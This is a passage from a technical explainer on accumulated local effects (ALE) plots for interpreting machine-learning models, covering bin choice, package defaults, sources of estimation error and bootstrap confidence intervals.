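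For a feature with only a few distinct values, such as the number of rooms, a quantile can also fall between two values, for example at 2.5 rooms. Seldon warns that this can produce jumps in the plot that obscure the true effect. If a feature has at most ten distinct values, alibi uses those values as the edges. If narrow equal-width bins are used for such a feature, most of them fall between whole numbers and are empty.

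The experiments here don't settle which kind of bin gives more accurate curves. Fritz used only quantile bins, and the largest test of automatic bins compared them only with equal-width ones.

### Letting the data choose: RHALE

Neither kind of bin depends on the model. One wide bin is enough where the slope is constant, but a sharp bend needs several narrow ones. *RHALE* ("robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE"), by Gkolemis and three co-authors, describes a method that chooses the bin edges from the local effects. Like DALE, the method uses derivatives, so it can try many sets of bins with little computation but doesn't work for tree-based models.

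At each value of x₁, the local effects of the rows have a mean and, if the feature interacts with others, some spread around it. In a wide bin, the measured variance of the local effects contains a second part, because the mean itself changes from one side of the bin to the other. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that

measured variance = variance due to interactions + bin error

where the bin error is the average squared distance between the mean slope at each point of the bin and the mean slope of the whole bin. It measures how much the straight line misses.

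The analyst can't observe the bin error directly, but can minimise its total by choosing the edges that minimise the sum of measured variance times bin width. This works because the interaction part of the variance, multiplied by bin width and summed over all bins, is the same for every choice of edges.

On its own, this criterion would favour ever narrower bins, so the method adds two restrictions. The cost of a bin is

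(1 − α · nₖ/n) × measured variance × width

where nₖ/n is the share of the rows in the bin. A typical α is 0.2, so a bin gets a discount of up to 20% for containing many rows. Each bin must also contain a minimum number of rows, typically n/20.

The search works from left to right and allows bin edges only at multiples of a smallest width, such as a hundredth of the feature's range. For each possible edge, it finds the best way to divide everything to the left by trying every position for the previous edge and reusing the best division already found up to that position. It rules out bins with too few rows. The result is the best division on that grid. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of allowed bins, and Gkolemis and colleagues report that the search takes a couple of seconds for about 100.

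Suppose x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and the local effects have the same mean and variance everywhere. With K equal bins, the objective is the variance times (1 − 0.2/K), which is smallest at K = 1. The method therefore uses a single bin and averages the local effects over all the rows, which is right because the correct curve is a straight line.

The discount can also be too large. Let f = x₁² + x₁x₃, with x₁ uniform between 0 and 1, and x₃ independent with mean 0. The mean slope is 2x₁, and the spread of the local effects is the standard deviation of x₃. Under the cost formula, one bin scores better than two when this standard deviation exceeds about 1.4. The plot then shows a straight line where the correct curve is a parabola. More data would not change this, since the formula uses only the share of rows in each bin. The minimum of n/20 rows per bin also allows at most 20 bins, regardless of the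 table's size. An analyst with a large dataset should lower both the discount and the minimum.

### The spread of local effects

The variance of the local slopes within each bin also shows whether a flat ALE curve means that the feature has no effect or that opposite effects cancel. Below the curve, the *RHALE* plot shows the mean and standard deviation of these slopes in each bin, with a violin plot of their distribution.

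Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate this with the function 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · 1(x₃ > 0), where 1(x₃ > 0) is 1 if x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is −5 for half of the rows and 5 for the other half, so its ALE curve is flat. With 100 rows and 20 equal bins, each bin holds about five rows, and the estimated slopes and spreads are far from their true values of 0 and 5. The automatic search uses a single bin and estimates both closely. The outline shows two clusters, at −5 and 5.

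In the same example, the plot for x₃ is flat with zero spread, and Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that x₃ is unrelated to the output. But moving x₃ from just below zero to just above it changes the prediction by 10x₂, which can be up to 10 in either direction. The method misses this jump because the derivative is zero on both sides of it, whereas ordinary ALE would find a large spread in the bin that contains zero.

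The method also draws a band around the curve. The band's half-width at x₁ is the square root of the sum, over all bins up to x₁, of squared bin width times measured variance, so it depends on the number of bins. If the spread is constant, using 16 equal bins instead of one makes the band four times narrower at the right-hand end, even though the model is the same. The standard deviations in the lower panel don't have this problem, so they are safer to read.

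### How well automatic bins did

Gkolemis and colleagues compared the method with equal-width bins on simulated data, using 500 rows in each of 30 runs. They computed the reference values from a million rows and 1,000 bins. The first function was piecewise linear in x₁, with slopes of 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 on stretches ending at 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and 1, plus an interaction with x₂. The method placed narrow bins on the two short stretches and wide bins over most of each long one. Its estimates of the average slope and of the spread were more accurate than those from any number of equal-width bins.

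This function suits the method because its slope is constant over long stretches and changes abruptly between them. The slope of the second function, 4x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂, changes steadily. For that function, the automatic bins came close to the best equal-width choice, which an analyst would not know in advance.

Gkolemis and colleagues also tested real data by training a neural network on house values in California. As a reference, they computed the effects of latitude and median income from all 15,639 training rows with 80 equal-width bins. They then repeated the calculation on random samples of 1,000 rows. The accuracy of the automatic bins again came close to or exceeded that of the best number of equal-width bins.

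These results are less informative than they seem because the error measure compares the estimated average slope in each bin with the correct average slope *in the same bin*. A single bin over the whole range would score well even if the correct curve had several peaks. The measure for the spread does penalise bins that are too wide, because the bin error inflates the measured variance. But neither measure gives the distance between the plotted curve and the correct one, which readers of the plot need to know. Equal-width bins are also a weak baseline for data with sparse tails, and most software uses quantiles.

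### What the software does by default

According to PiML, there is no standard for choosing the number of bins. The plot may be inaccurate with too few bins, and the curve has "many small ups and downs" with too many. Most users therefore get their package's default, and the defaults differ widely. The table shows the approximate result for a feature without repeated values.

| Package | Default rule | With 200 rows | With 20,000 rows |
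|---|---|---|---|
| ALEPlot (R) | 40 bins | 40 bins of 5 rows | 40 bins of 500 rows |
| iml (R) | 20 bins | 20 bins of 10 rows | 20 bins of 1,000 rows |
| alibi (Python) | More than 4 rows per bin | Up to 40 bins of 5 rows | Up to 4,000 bins of 5 rows |
| effectplots (R) | Sturges' rule | About 9 bins of unequal size | About 16 bins of unequal size |

Apley's *Package 'ALEPlot'* gives 40 bins, though the software may use fewer if a feature has many repeated values. The iml manual page *Effect of a feature on predictions* gives 20, and iml also lets users supply their own bin edges. Neither package has an option for a minimum number of rows per bin.

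In alibi, users set the minimum number of rows per bin rather than the number of bins. Seldon's *ALE* describes the default as at least four rows per bin, but the code requires more than four. The code searches for a large number of quantile bins that meets this condition, though it doesn't always find the largest. The software joins the ALE values at the bin edges with straight lines and marks the feature's deciles on the axis, so a reader can see where the lines are long.

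*Package 'effectplots'* (Mayer, 2025) uses Sturges' rule, a histogram formula that sets the number of bins at about log₂ n + 1, where n is the number of rows. The rule does not depend on the model. To keep a single outlier from stretching every bin, the package ignores values more than two interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles when it sets the range of the bins, and puts those rows into the outermost bins. But it then sets the value of a row far out in the tail to the edges of the outermost bin, which moves the row further than the bin's width. The package uses at most 200 randomly chosen rows per bin and has no minimum. It leaves out numerical features with 13 or fewer distinct values.

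The guide to PyALE gives no default number of bins, and its examples use 5, 50 and 100. PiML, which builds on PyALE, uses 100 bins and a sample of 2,000 rows, or about 20 rows per bin. For scikit-explain, another Python package, the documentation page *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* gives 30. Two manuals for the same R package list different maximums for a single feature: *Package ‘ale’* gives 1,000 bins, while *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* gives 10. Two analysts with the same model and data can therefore get quite different plots.

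The rules also behave differently as the data grow. ALEPlot and iml use fixed numbers of bins, so their discretisation bias remains. With alibi's rule, the estimated height of a tree's jump still depends on about five rows. Under Sturges' rule, both errors eventually shrink, but the number of bins grows very slowly, reaching only 21 for a million rows.

### A procedure

No default choice of bins suits every model. An analyst can check whether the choice matters by comparing ALE curves computed with different bins, and even four such curves need fewer predictions than a typical PD plot.

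1. **Redraw the curve with 10, 20, 40 and 80 quantile bins.** Doubling the number keeps all the old edges, so the curves share 11 of them. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the rise between two shared edges is exactly the same in all four plots. Where it differs, the feature interacts with others and the result depends on which rows the bins group together.
2. **Plot the bins along with the curve.** For equal-width bins, the analyst should show the number of rows in each one, and for quantile bins the edges, since the counts are nearly equal. PyALE returns the counts with the curve, and effectplots returns both the counts and the widths. A long straight segment over a wide bin is only an average slope.
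3. **Distrust any feature of the curve that comes and goes.** A peak that appears with 40 bins, vanishes with 80 and has another height with 20 is probably noise. A shape that stays the same from 10 bins to 80 doesn't depend on the bins.
4. **Check narrow effects separately.** A real effect can be too narrow for the coarse plots, like the bump between 4.9 and 5.1. The analyst can set extra edges around the suspected place, which iml and alibi both allow, and look at how many rows support it.

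Fritz's last two experiments show that a narrow effect is less likely to be noise if it keeps its size as the bins get finer. The bump was missing with 20 and 30 bins, but once an edge fell inside it, its height was always 10, because the function has no interaction. The height of the two-feature step kept changing as the bins narrowed, from less than 1 to 3.

Agreement between the four curves is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all four use the same rows and the same fitted model. If the few rows above 3 carats are unusual, they will distort the end of the curve however many bins are used.

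## How much of an ALE curve is noise?

An ALE curve varies with the sample of rows used to estimate it, even when the model stays fixed (estimation variance). It also varies with the training run, because other training rows would have produced a different f (model variance). Redrawing the curve with different bins doesn't measure either kind of variance.

### Small differences, added up

Suppose a model's predictions rise by 1 over the range of x₁, and an analyst uses 1,000 rows and 50 bins. The average bin effect is then 0.02. Suppose also that f is slightly irregular, so each prediction is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two predictions then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14, seven times the average bin effect. Averaging over the 20 rows in a bin reduces this to about 0.03, which is still larger than the effect.

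Each bin's error stays in the running sum, so if the first bin effect is 0.03 too high, the rest of the curve is also 0.03 too high before centring. The 50 errors partly cancel because some are positive and some negative, but at the right-hand end their sum still has a standard deviation of about 0.22. A PD curve from the same model and rows has a standard deviation of 0.1/√1000 ≈ 0.003 at any single value of x₁.

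PD avoids the problem by using the same rows at every step. The step that ends at the edge z₂ adds the predictions at z₂ and the next step subtracts them, so their errors cancel and only the errors at the two ends of the curve remain. ALE uses different rows on each side of z₂, so the errors there don't cancel.

Centring moves some of the noise from the right-hand end of the curve to the left. If there are many bins with equally large errors, the centred curve's standard deviation at either end is 58% of the uncentred curve's standard deviation at its right-hand end (0.13 in the example). In the middle it is 29% (0.06). A wiggle near either end of an ALE plot is therefore weaker evidence of a real effect than one of the same size near the centre.

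### How the noise grows with the number of bins

Heiß and colleagues prove that, if no bin is empty, the estimation variance of the uncentred curve at its right-hand end is

Σₖ σₖ²/nₖ

where nₖ is the number of rows in bin k and σₖ² is the variance of the differences among the rows that fall into that bin. With n/K rows in each bin, this becomes (K/n) Σₖ σₖ². The factor K/n suggests that more bins always mean more noise, but σₖ² also depends on K, and how it does so depends on the model.

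Take a smooth model first. If x₁ has a range of length R and the bins have equal widths, each difference is about R/K times the slope. Let v be the variance of the slopes among the rows in a bin. Then σₖ² ≈ vR²/K², and the sum over K bins is

(K/n) × K × vR²/K² = vR²/n

The number of bins cancels. Narrower bins average fewer rows, but the differences are smaller in the same proportion.

Now suppose the prediction jumps by J at a single value of x₁, but only for a share p of the rows, and is otherwise constant in x₁. Only the bin that contains the jump has any scatter. Each difference in it is J with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of J²p(1 − p), so the variance of the curve is

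K J²p(1 − p)/n

This grows in proportion to K, which is why Fritz's estimated steps were unreliable with many bins.

Finally, suppose every prediction has independent noise with standard deviation σ, as in the opening example. Each difference then has a variance of 2σ² however narrow the bins are, and the total is

(K/n) × K × 2σ² = 2σ²K²/n

The table shows the standard deviation at the right-hand end for 1,000 rows. The smooth model has R = 1 and v = 1, the jump has J = 1 and affects half of the rows, and the noise has σ = 0.1.

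| Bins | Smooth model | One jump | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The number of bins matters little for a smooth model, so an analyst can use many to reduce discretisation bias, as long as none is empty. But with independent noise, going from 10 bins to 50 makes the curve five times noisier.

### Which models behave like this?

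Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, similarly divide their models into those that learn smooth functions (support vector machines and neural networks) and those that learn step functions (random forests and boosted trees). A single small tree has a few jumps, so its ALE curve gets noisier in proportion to K.

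For forests and boosted trees, which have thousands of small jumps, how fast the variance grows should depend on the width of the bins. If a bin contains many jumps, the irregularities at its two edges are nearly unrelated, and the variance grows with K², as it does for independent noise. Once the bins are narrower than the typical distance between splits, most rows fall into the same leaves at both edges, and the growth slows to K. The noise is truly independent only if the model's output is itself random, as in a simulator that draws new random numbers for every prediction.

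Cook and colleagues ran into this problem with trees when they plotted the slopes of PD curves for about 2,900 houses in Ames, Iowa, with log price as the outcome. For the effect of floor area, the scale of the plot ran to 0.0006 per square foot for the smooth models but to 0.010 for the tree models, whose plots they call "quite volatile". Using fewer points makes the plots easier to read but less precise, which is the same trade-off as using fewer bins. For trees, Cook and colleagues prefer to look at the PD curve itself. An analyst who uses ALE can't avoid the noisy differences this way, because the ALE curve is a sum of them.

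### Four sources of error

So far the model has been fixed. Heiß and colleagues compare the estimated curve with the curve of the true function that generated the data, so the difference also includes errors from training. They split the average squared error into four components.

- Model bias is the systematic error of the learning algorithm, averaged over many training sets. For ALE, only errors in the differences between predictions near the data count.
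- Estimation bias comes from the calculation. For ALE it consists of discretisation bias and the effect of empty bins. PD has none if the analyst uses held-out rows.
- Model variance is the scatter between models trained on different samples. For ALE it depends on how much the differences vary from one model to the next, so a model that predicts 0.3 too much everywhere does no harm.
- Estimation variance is the scatter from using a finite number of rows.

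The average squared error is the square of the total bias plus the two variances.

To measure these components, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three known functions, with 1,250 or 10,000 rows. They fitted boosted trees and an additive model with smooth curves and terms for pairs of features. Each model had a tuned version and an overfitted one, whose settings they chose by hand so that it fit the training data well and new data poorly. They repeated every combination 30 times with newly simulated data. To isolate estimation variance, they also kept each of the 30 models fixed and computed its curves on 30 fresh samples.

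They used 100 grid points for every curve, or about 100 bins. That is many for 1,250 rows, and it makes ALE look noisier than it would with iml's default of 20 bins. But they computed the reference curves with the same bins, so their figures for ALE contain no discretisation bias.

### When ALE's error is smaller

The first function is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, where all features are standard normal and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Because of the interaction, the true PD and ALE curves for x₁ differ. The PD curve is a straight line with slope 1, and the ALE curve is x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1). The table shows each method's mean squared error against its own true curve for x₁, with 1,250 rows.

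| Model | Rows used for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned boosted trees | Training | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Tuned boosted trees | Held-out | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Tuned boosted trees | Cross-validation | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| Tuned additive model | Training | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Tuned additive model | Held-out | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Tuned additive model | Cross-validation | 0.005 | 0.010 |

With the boosted trees, ALE's error on the training rows is about a seventeenth of PD's. Nearly all of PD's error is bias, as we would expect from trees that predict systematically wrong values in the empty corners. More data helped ALE much more proportionally. With 10,000 rows in total, ALE's held-out error fell from 0.047 to 0.005, while PD's fell from 0.301 to 0.180.

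The additive model contains the right kind of terms, so it also predicts well in the corners. PD is then accurate too, and more accurate than ALE both on held-out rows and under cross-validation.

Noise can cancel ALE's advantage over PD even at a correlation of 0.9. For the overfitted boosted trees on held-out rows, the reported bias and variance imply an error of about 0.52 for ALE and 0.19 for PD. The ALE curve has less bias, but its variance is six times larger.

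### When ALE's error is larger

The second function is a standard test case, 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, with independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1. PD and ALE have the same true curve here, and the moved points stay within the data, so avoiding extrapolation gives ALE no advantage. The table shows the total variance (model plus estimation variance) of the curves for x₁ with 1,250 rows.

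| Model | Rows used for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted boosted trees | Training | 0.086 | 1.025 |
| Overfitted boosted trees | Held-out | 0.112 | 4.660 |
| Overfitted boosted trees | Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.657 |
| Tuned boosted trees | Training | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Tuned boosted trees | Held-out | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| Tuned boosted trees | Cross-validation | 0.019 | 0.030 |

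The true curve for x₁ rises by about 7 and has a variance of about 4.8. An ALE curve from the overfitted trees and the held-out rows is therefore about half noise. PD's variance for the same model is 42 times smaller. With the tuned trees, ALE is only 1.5 times as noisy as PD on training rows and 3.3 times as noisy on held-out rows.

Of the variance of 4.66, about 3.1 is estimation variance and 1.5 is model variance. The held-out set had 250 rows, or two to three per bin. Irregularities of about 0.5 in each prediction would be enough for that much estimation variance, by the formula for independent noise and allowing for centring. The noise in the outcomes had a standard deviation of about 1, so an overfitted model could easily have picked up irregularities of that size.

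The results for x₄ support this explanation. This feature has no interactions in the true function, so the estimation variance of its ALE curve would be zero for a correct model. For the overfitted trees, it was 3.8 on the held-out rows. Heiß and colleagues note that boosted trees can learn interactions that aren't in the true function, and the local effects then differ between rows where they should be the same.

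An analyst who checks a model's accuracy on held-out data would normally reject the overfitted trees before plotting anything. A larger dataset also helps. The variance of the overfitted trees' ALE curve on held-out data was 0.19 with 10,000 rows, compared with 4.66 for the smaller dataset, although the two sizes used different settings.

### Training rows or held-out rows?

Some analysts prefer to compute PD and ALE plots on the training rows because there are more of them, and others prefer held-out rows because the model may have overfitted. Held-out rows are safer for permutation importance, since an overfitted model has an unrealistically small error on its training data. ALE doesn't use the outcomes, so overfitting can't bias the curve in this way. Averaging over the training rows could still bias it in other ways, because f depends on those rows.

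Heiß and colleagues compared three ways to choose the rows for training the model and computing the curve. In the first, they used all the rows for both. In the second, they trained on 80% of the rows and computed the curve on the other 20%. In the third, five-fold cross-validation, they computed a curve on each fifth of the rows using a model trained on the other four fifths, then averaged the five curves.

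They found that the bias from using training rows was negligible, even for overfitted models, and that the number of rows mattered more. Training rows and cross-validation gave the lowest errors in most cases, and the single held-out set gave the highest variance. This is good evidence against holding rows back just for an ALE plot, but it comes from small sets of features and two kinds of model.

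The held-out ALE curves were also more biased than the training curves. Heiß and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. If any given row has a 1% chance of falling in each of 100 bins, then with 250 rows a bin is empty with probability 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8%. If the software counts an empty bin as no change, the curve loses about 8% of its height. This roughly matches the result for the tuned additive model in the correlated example, where the bias on held-out rows was 0.08 and the true curve has a standard deviation a little above 1.

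Cross-validation doesn't fix this, because each of the five curves also comes from 250 rows and has its own empty bins. That probably explains why ALE's error for the tuned trees was twice as high under cross-validation (0.032) as on training rows (0.016), although the variance was slightly lower. With about 20 bins per fold, almost none would be empty.

Cross-validation does reduce model variance, because it averages over five models. For the overfitted trees and x₁ in the second function, the model variance was 0.43 with training rows and 0.08 with cross-validation. The averaged curve is a better estimate of the true relationship, but it doesn't belong to any single model. Someone who has to explain the model a bank uses needs that model's own curve, including its noise.

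Okoli (2023), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, goes further, arguing that the choice between training and test sets is part of developing a model. Once analysts have chosen an algorithm and its settings, they usually train the final model on all the data, and Okoli recommends computing ALE from that model and all the rows. Heiß and colleagues' results support this advice.

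### The error once every bin has a row

In a separate experiment, Heiß and colleagues computed the curves directly from the true function instead of a model, using between 10 and 1,000,000 rows, so the only errors came from the calculation itself. For x₄, which has no interactions, PD's error was negligible at every sample size. ALE's error was large until the number of rows reached the number of bins, then dropped sharply.

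This fits additive recovery, which needs only one row per bin. Heiß and colleagues suggest that each bin can then, in principle, contain a row. If the bins are fixed in advance, that can't be the whole explanation, because 100 random rows leave about 37 of 100 bins empty on average.

For x₁, which interacts with x₂, the error moved gradually from about K/n in small samples towards 1/n in larger ones. The true function is smooth, so the calculation above predicts a variance of order 1/n for any K. The excess error in small samples probably comes from bins with no rows, which the calculation doesn't cover.

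### Intervals for a fixed model

An analyst with one dataset can't repeat the simulation, but can estimate the scatter with the bootstrap. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing rows at random from the existing table, with replacement, until the new table has as many rows as the original. Some rows then appear several times and others not at all. The procedure for ALE is as follows.

1. Set the bin edges from the full dataset and keep them. Otherwise each resample would have its own quantiles, and the curves would have no common edges to compare.
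2. Draw a resample of n rows.
3. Compute the ALE curve on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. At each edge, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the curves as the limits of a 95% interval.

Okoli calls this data-only bootstrapping because the model stays the same. The interval covers estimation variance but not model variance. For the uncentred curve, an analyst can get almost the same information without resampling, by estimating σₖ² in each bin and adding up σₖ²/nₖ from the leftmost bin to a given bin edge. The square root of the sum is the standard error at that edge.

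The interval can be much too narrow when the bins hold few rows. In Fritz's last experiment, one step came out six times too high because all five rows in its bin had the same jump. Every resample of those rows gives the same step, so the step's interval has no width. Resampling can also leave bins empty. With 200 rows in 40 bins of five, more than 20% of resamples have at least one empty bin.

Packages calculate intervals differently, and some offer none. Okoli lists ALEPlot, iml and alibi among those without them. Okoli's own package, ale, sets the number of resamples to zero by default, according to its manual, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, so it draws no interval unless the user asks for one.

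PyALE calculates intervals from the t distribution. Okoli rejects this because there is no reason to expect ALE values to follow that distribution. The objection matters most for bins with few rows, because the average of 50 local effects is usually close to normal even if the individual effects are not.

The Python package ALEPython samples only 10% of the rows for each curve. Since estimation variance is roughly proportional to 1/n, these curves scatter about three times as widely as curves from the full dataset, and the resulting interval is too wide by the same factor unless the software corrects for it.

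### Intervals that include the training

To include model variance, the analyst also trains a new model on each resample and computes the curve from that model. Cook and colleagues do this for PD curves and their slopes, and Okoli does it for ALE and calls it model bootstrapping.

A linear regression shows how the two intervals differ. If a feature has no interactions in the model, its local effect is the same for every row, so an interval for the fixed model has no width (apart from a small shift from centring). But the coefficient is uncertain. In Cook and colleagues' regression on the Ames houses, 100 more square feet raised the logarithm of the price by 0.0235. The usual regression formula gave a standard error of 0.00095 and refitting the model on each resample gave 0.00093, while the fixed-model bootstrap would have given zero.

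By refitting, Cook and colleagues also found where they couldn't determine the slope of a more flexible model, a support vector machine. Its predicted price rose with plot size up to about 15,000 square feet, but beyond that the interval for the slope included zero.

Okoli demonstrates the effect on ALE with data on 160 schools, using an additive model that predicts each school's average score in a mathematics test. With the model fixed, the bands were narrow around most curves and wide only for the students' socioeconomic status. Refitting the model generally made them much wider. Okoli compares the bands with the range that contains the ALE curves of 95% of random features, and counts an effect as significant only where the band lies outside this range. The bands for the share of girls and a measure of discrimination overlapped the range everywhere. School size and the share of students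 on the academic track had significant effects only at extreme values.

Okoli recommends refitting for small datasets (as a rough rule, most with fewer than 2,000 rows) and considers the fixed model sufficient for larger ones if the analyst chose its settings by cross-validation. Cross-validation protects against a badly chosen model, but it doesn't remove model variance. In Heiß and colleagues' second function, the tuned trees had a total ALE variance of 0.034 for x₁ on training rows, of which about 0.023 was model variance. An interval for the fixed model would be little more than half as wide as one that covers the total variance.

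I think the choice of interval depends more on the analyst's question than on the size of the dataset. For an auditor who wants to know how a particular lending model treats income, the fixed-model interval is right even with 200 rows, because the model isn't a random quantity. A researcher who wants to know how income relates to default should refit the model even with 20,000 rows, if computing time allows.

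Refitting has its own problems. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so each new model has less information than the original, and a flexible model may fit the repeated rows too closely. Okoli also points out that refitting shows the consequences of overfitting but doesn't reduce it. With only 100 resamples, the limits of a 95% interval depend on the two or three most extreme curves on each side.

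Neither interval accounts for bias. In the correlated example with tuned trees, the PD curve for x₁ on training rows had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across repetitions and a bias of about 0.52, so a bootstrap would usually produce a narrow band around a wrong curve. For ALE, the standard deviation and the bias were both about 0.09, so a 95% band would still miss the true curve more than 5% of the time.
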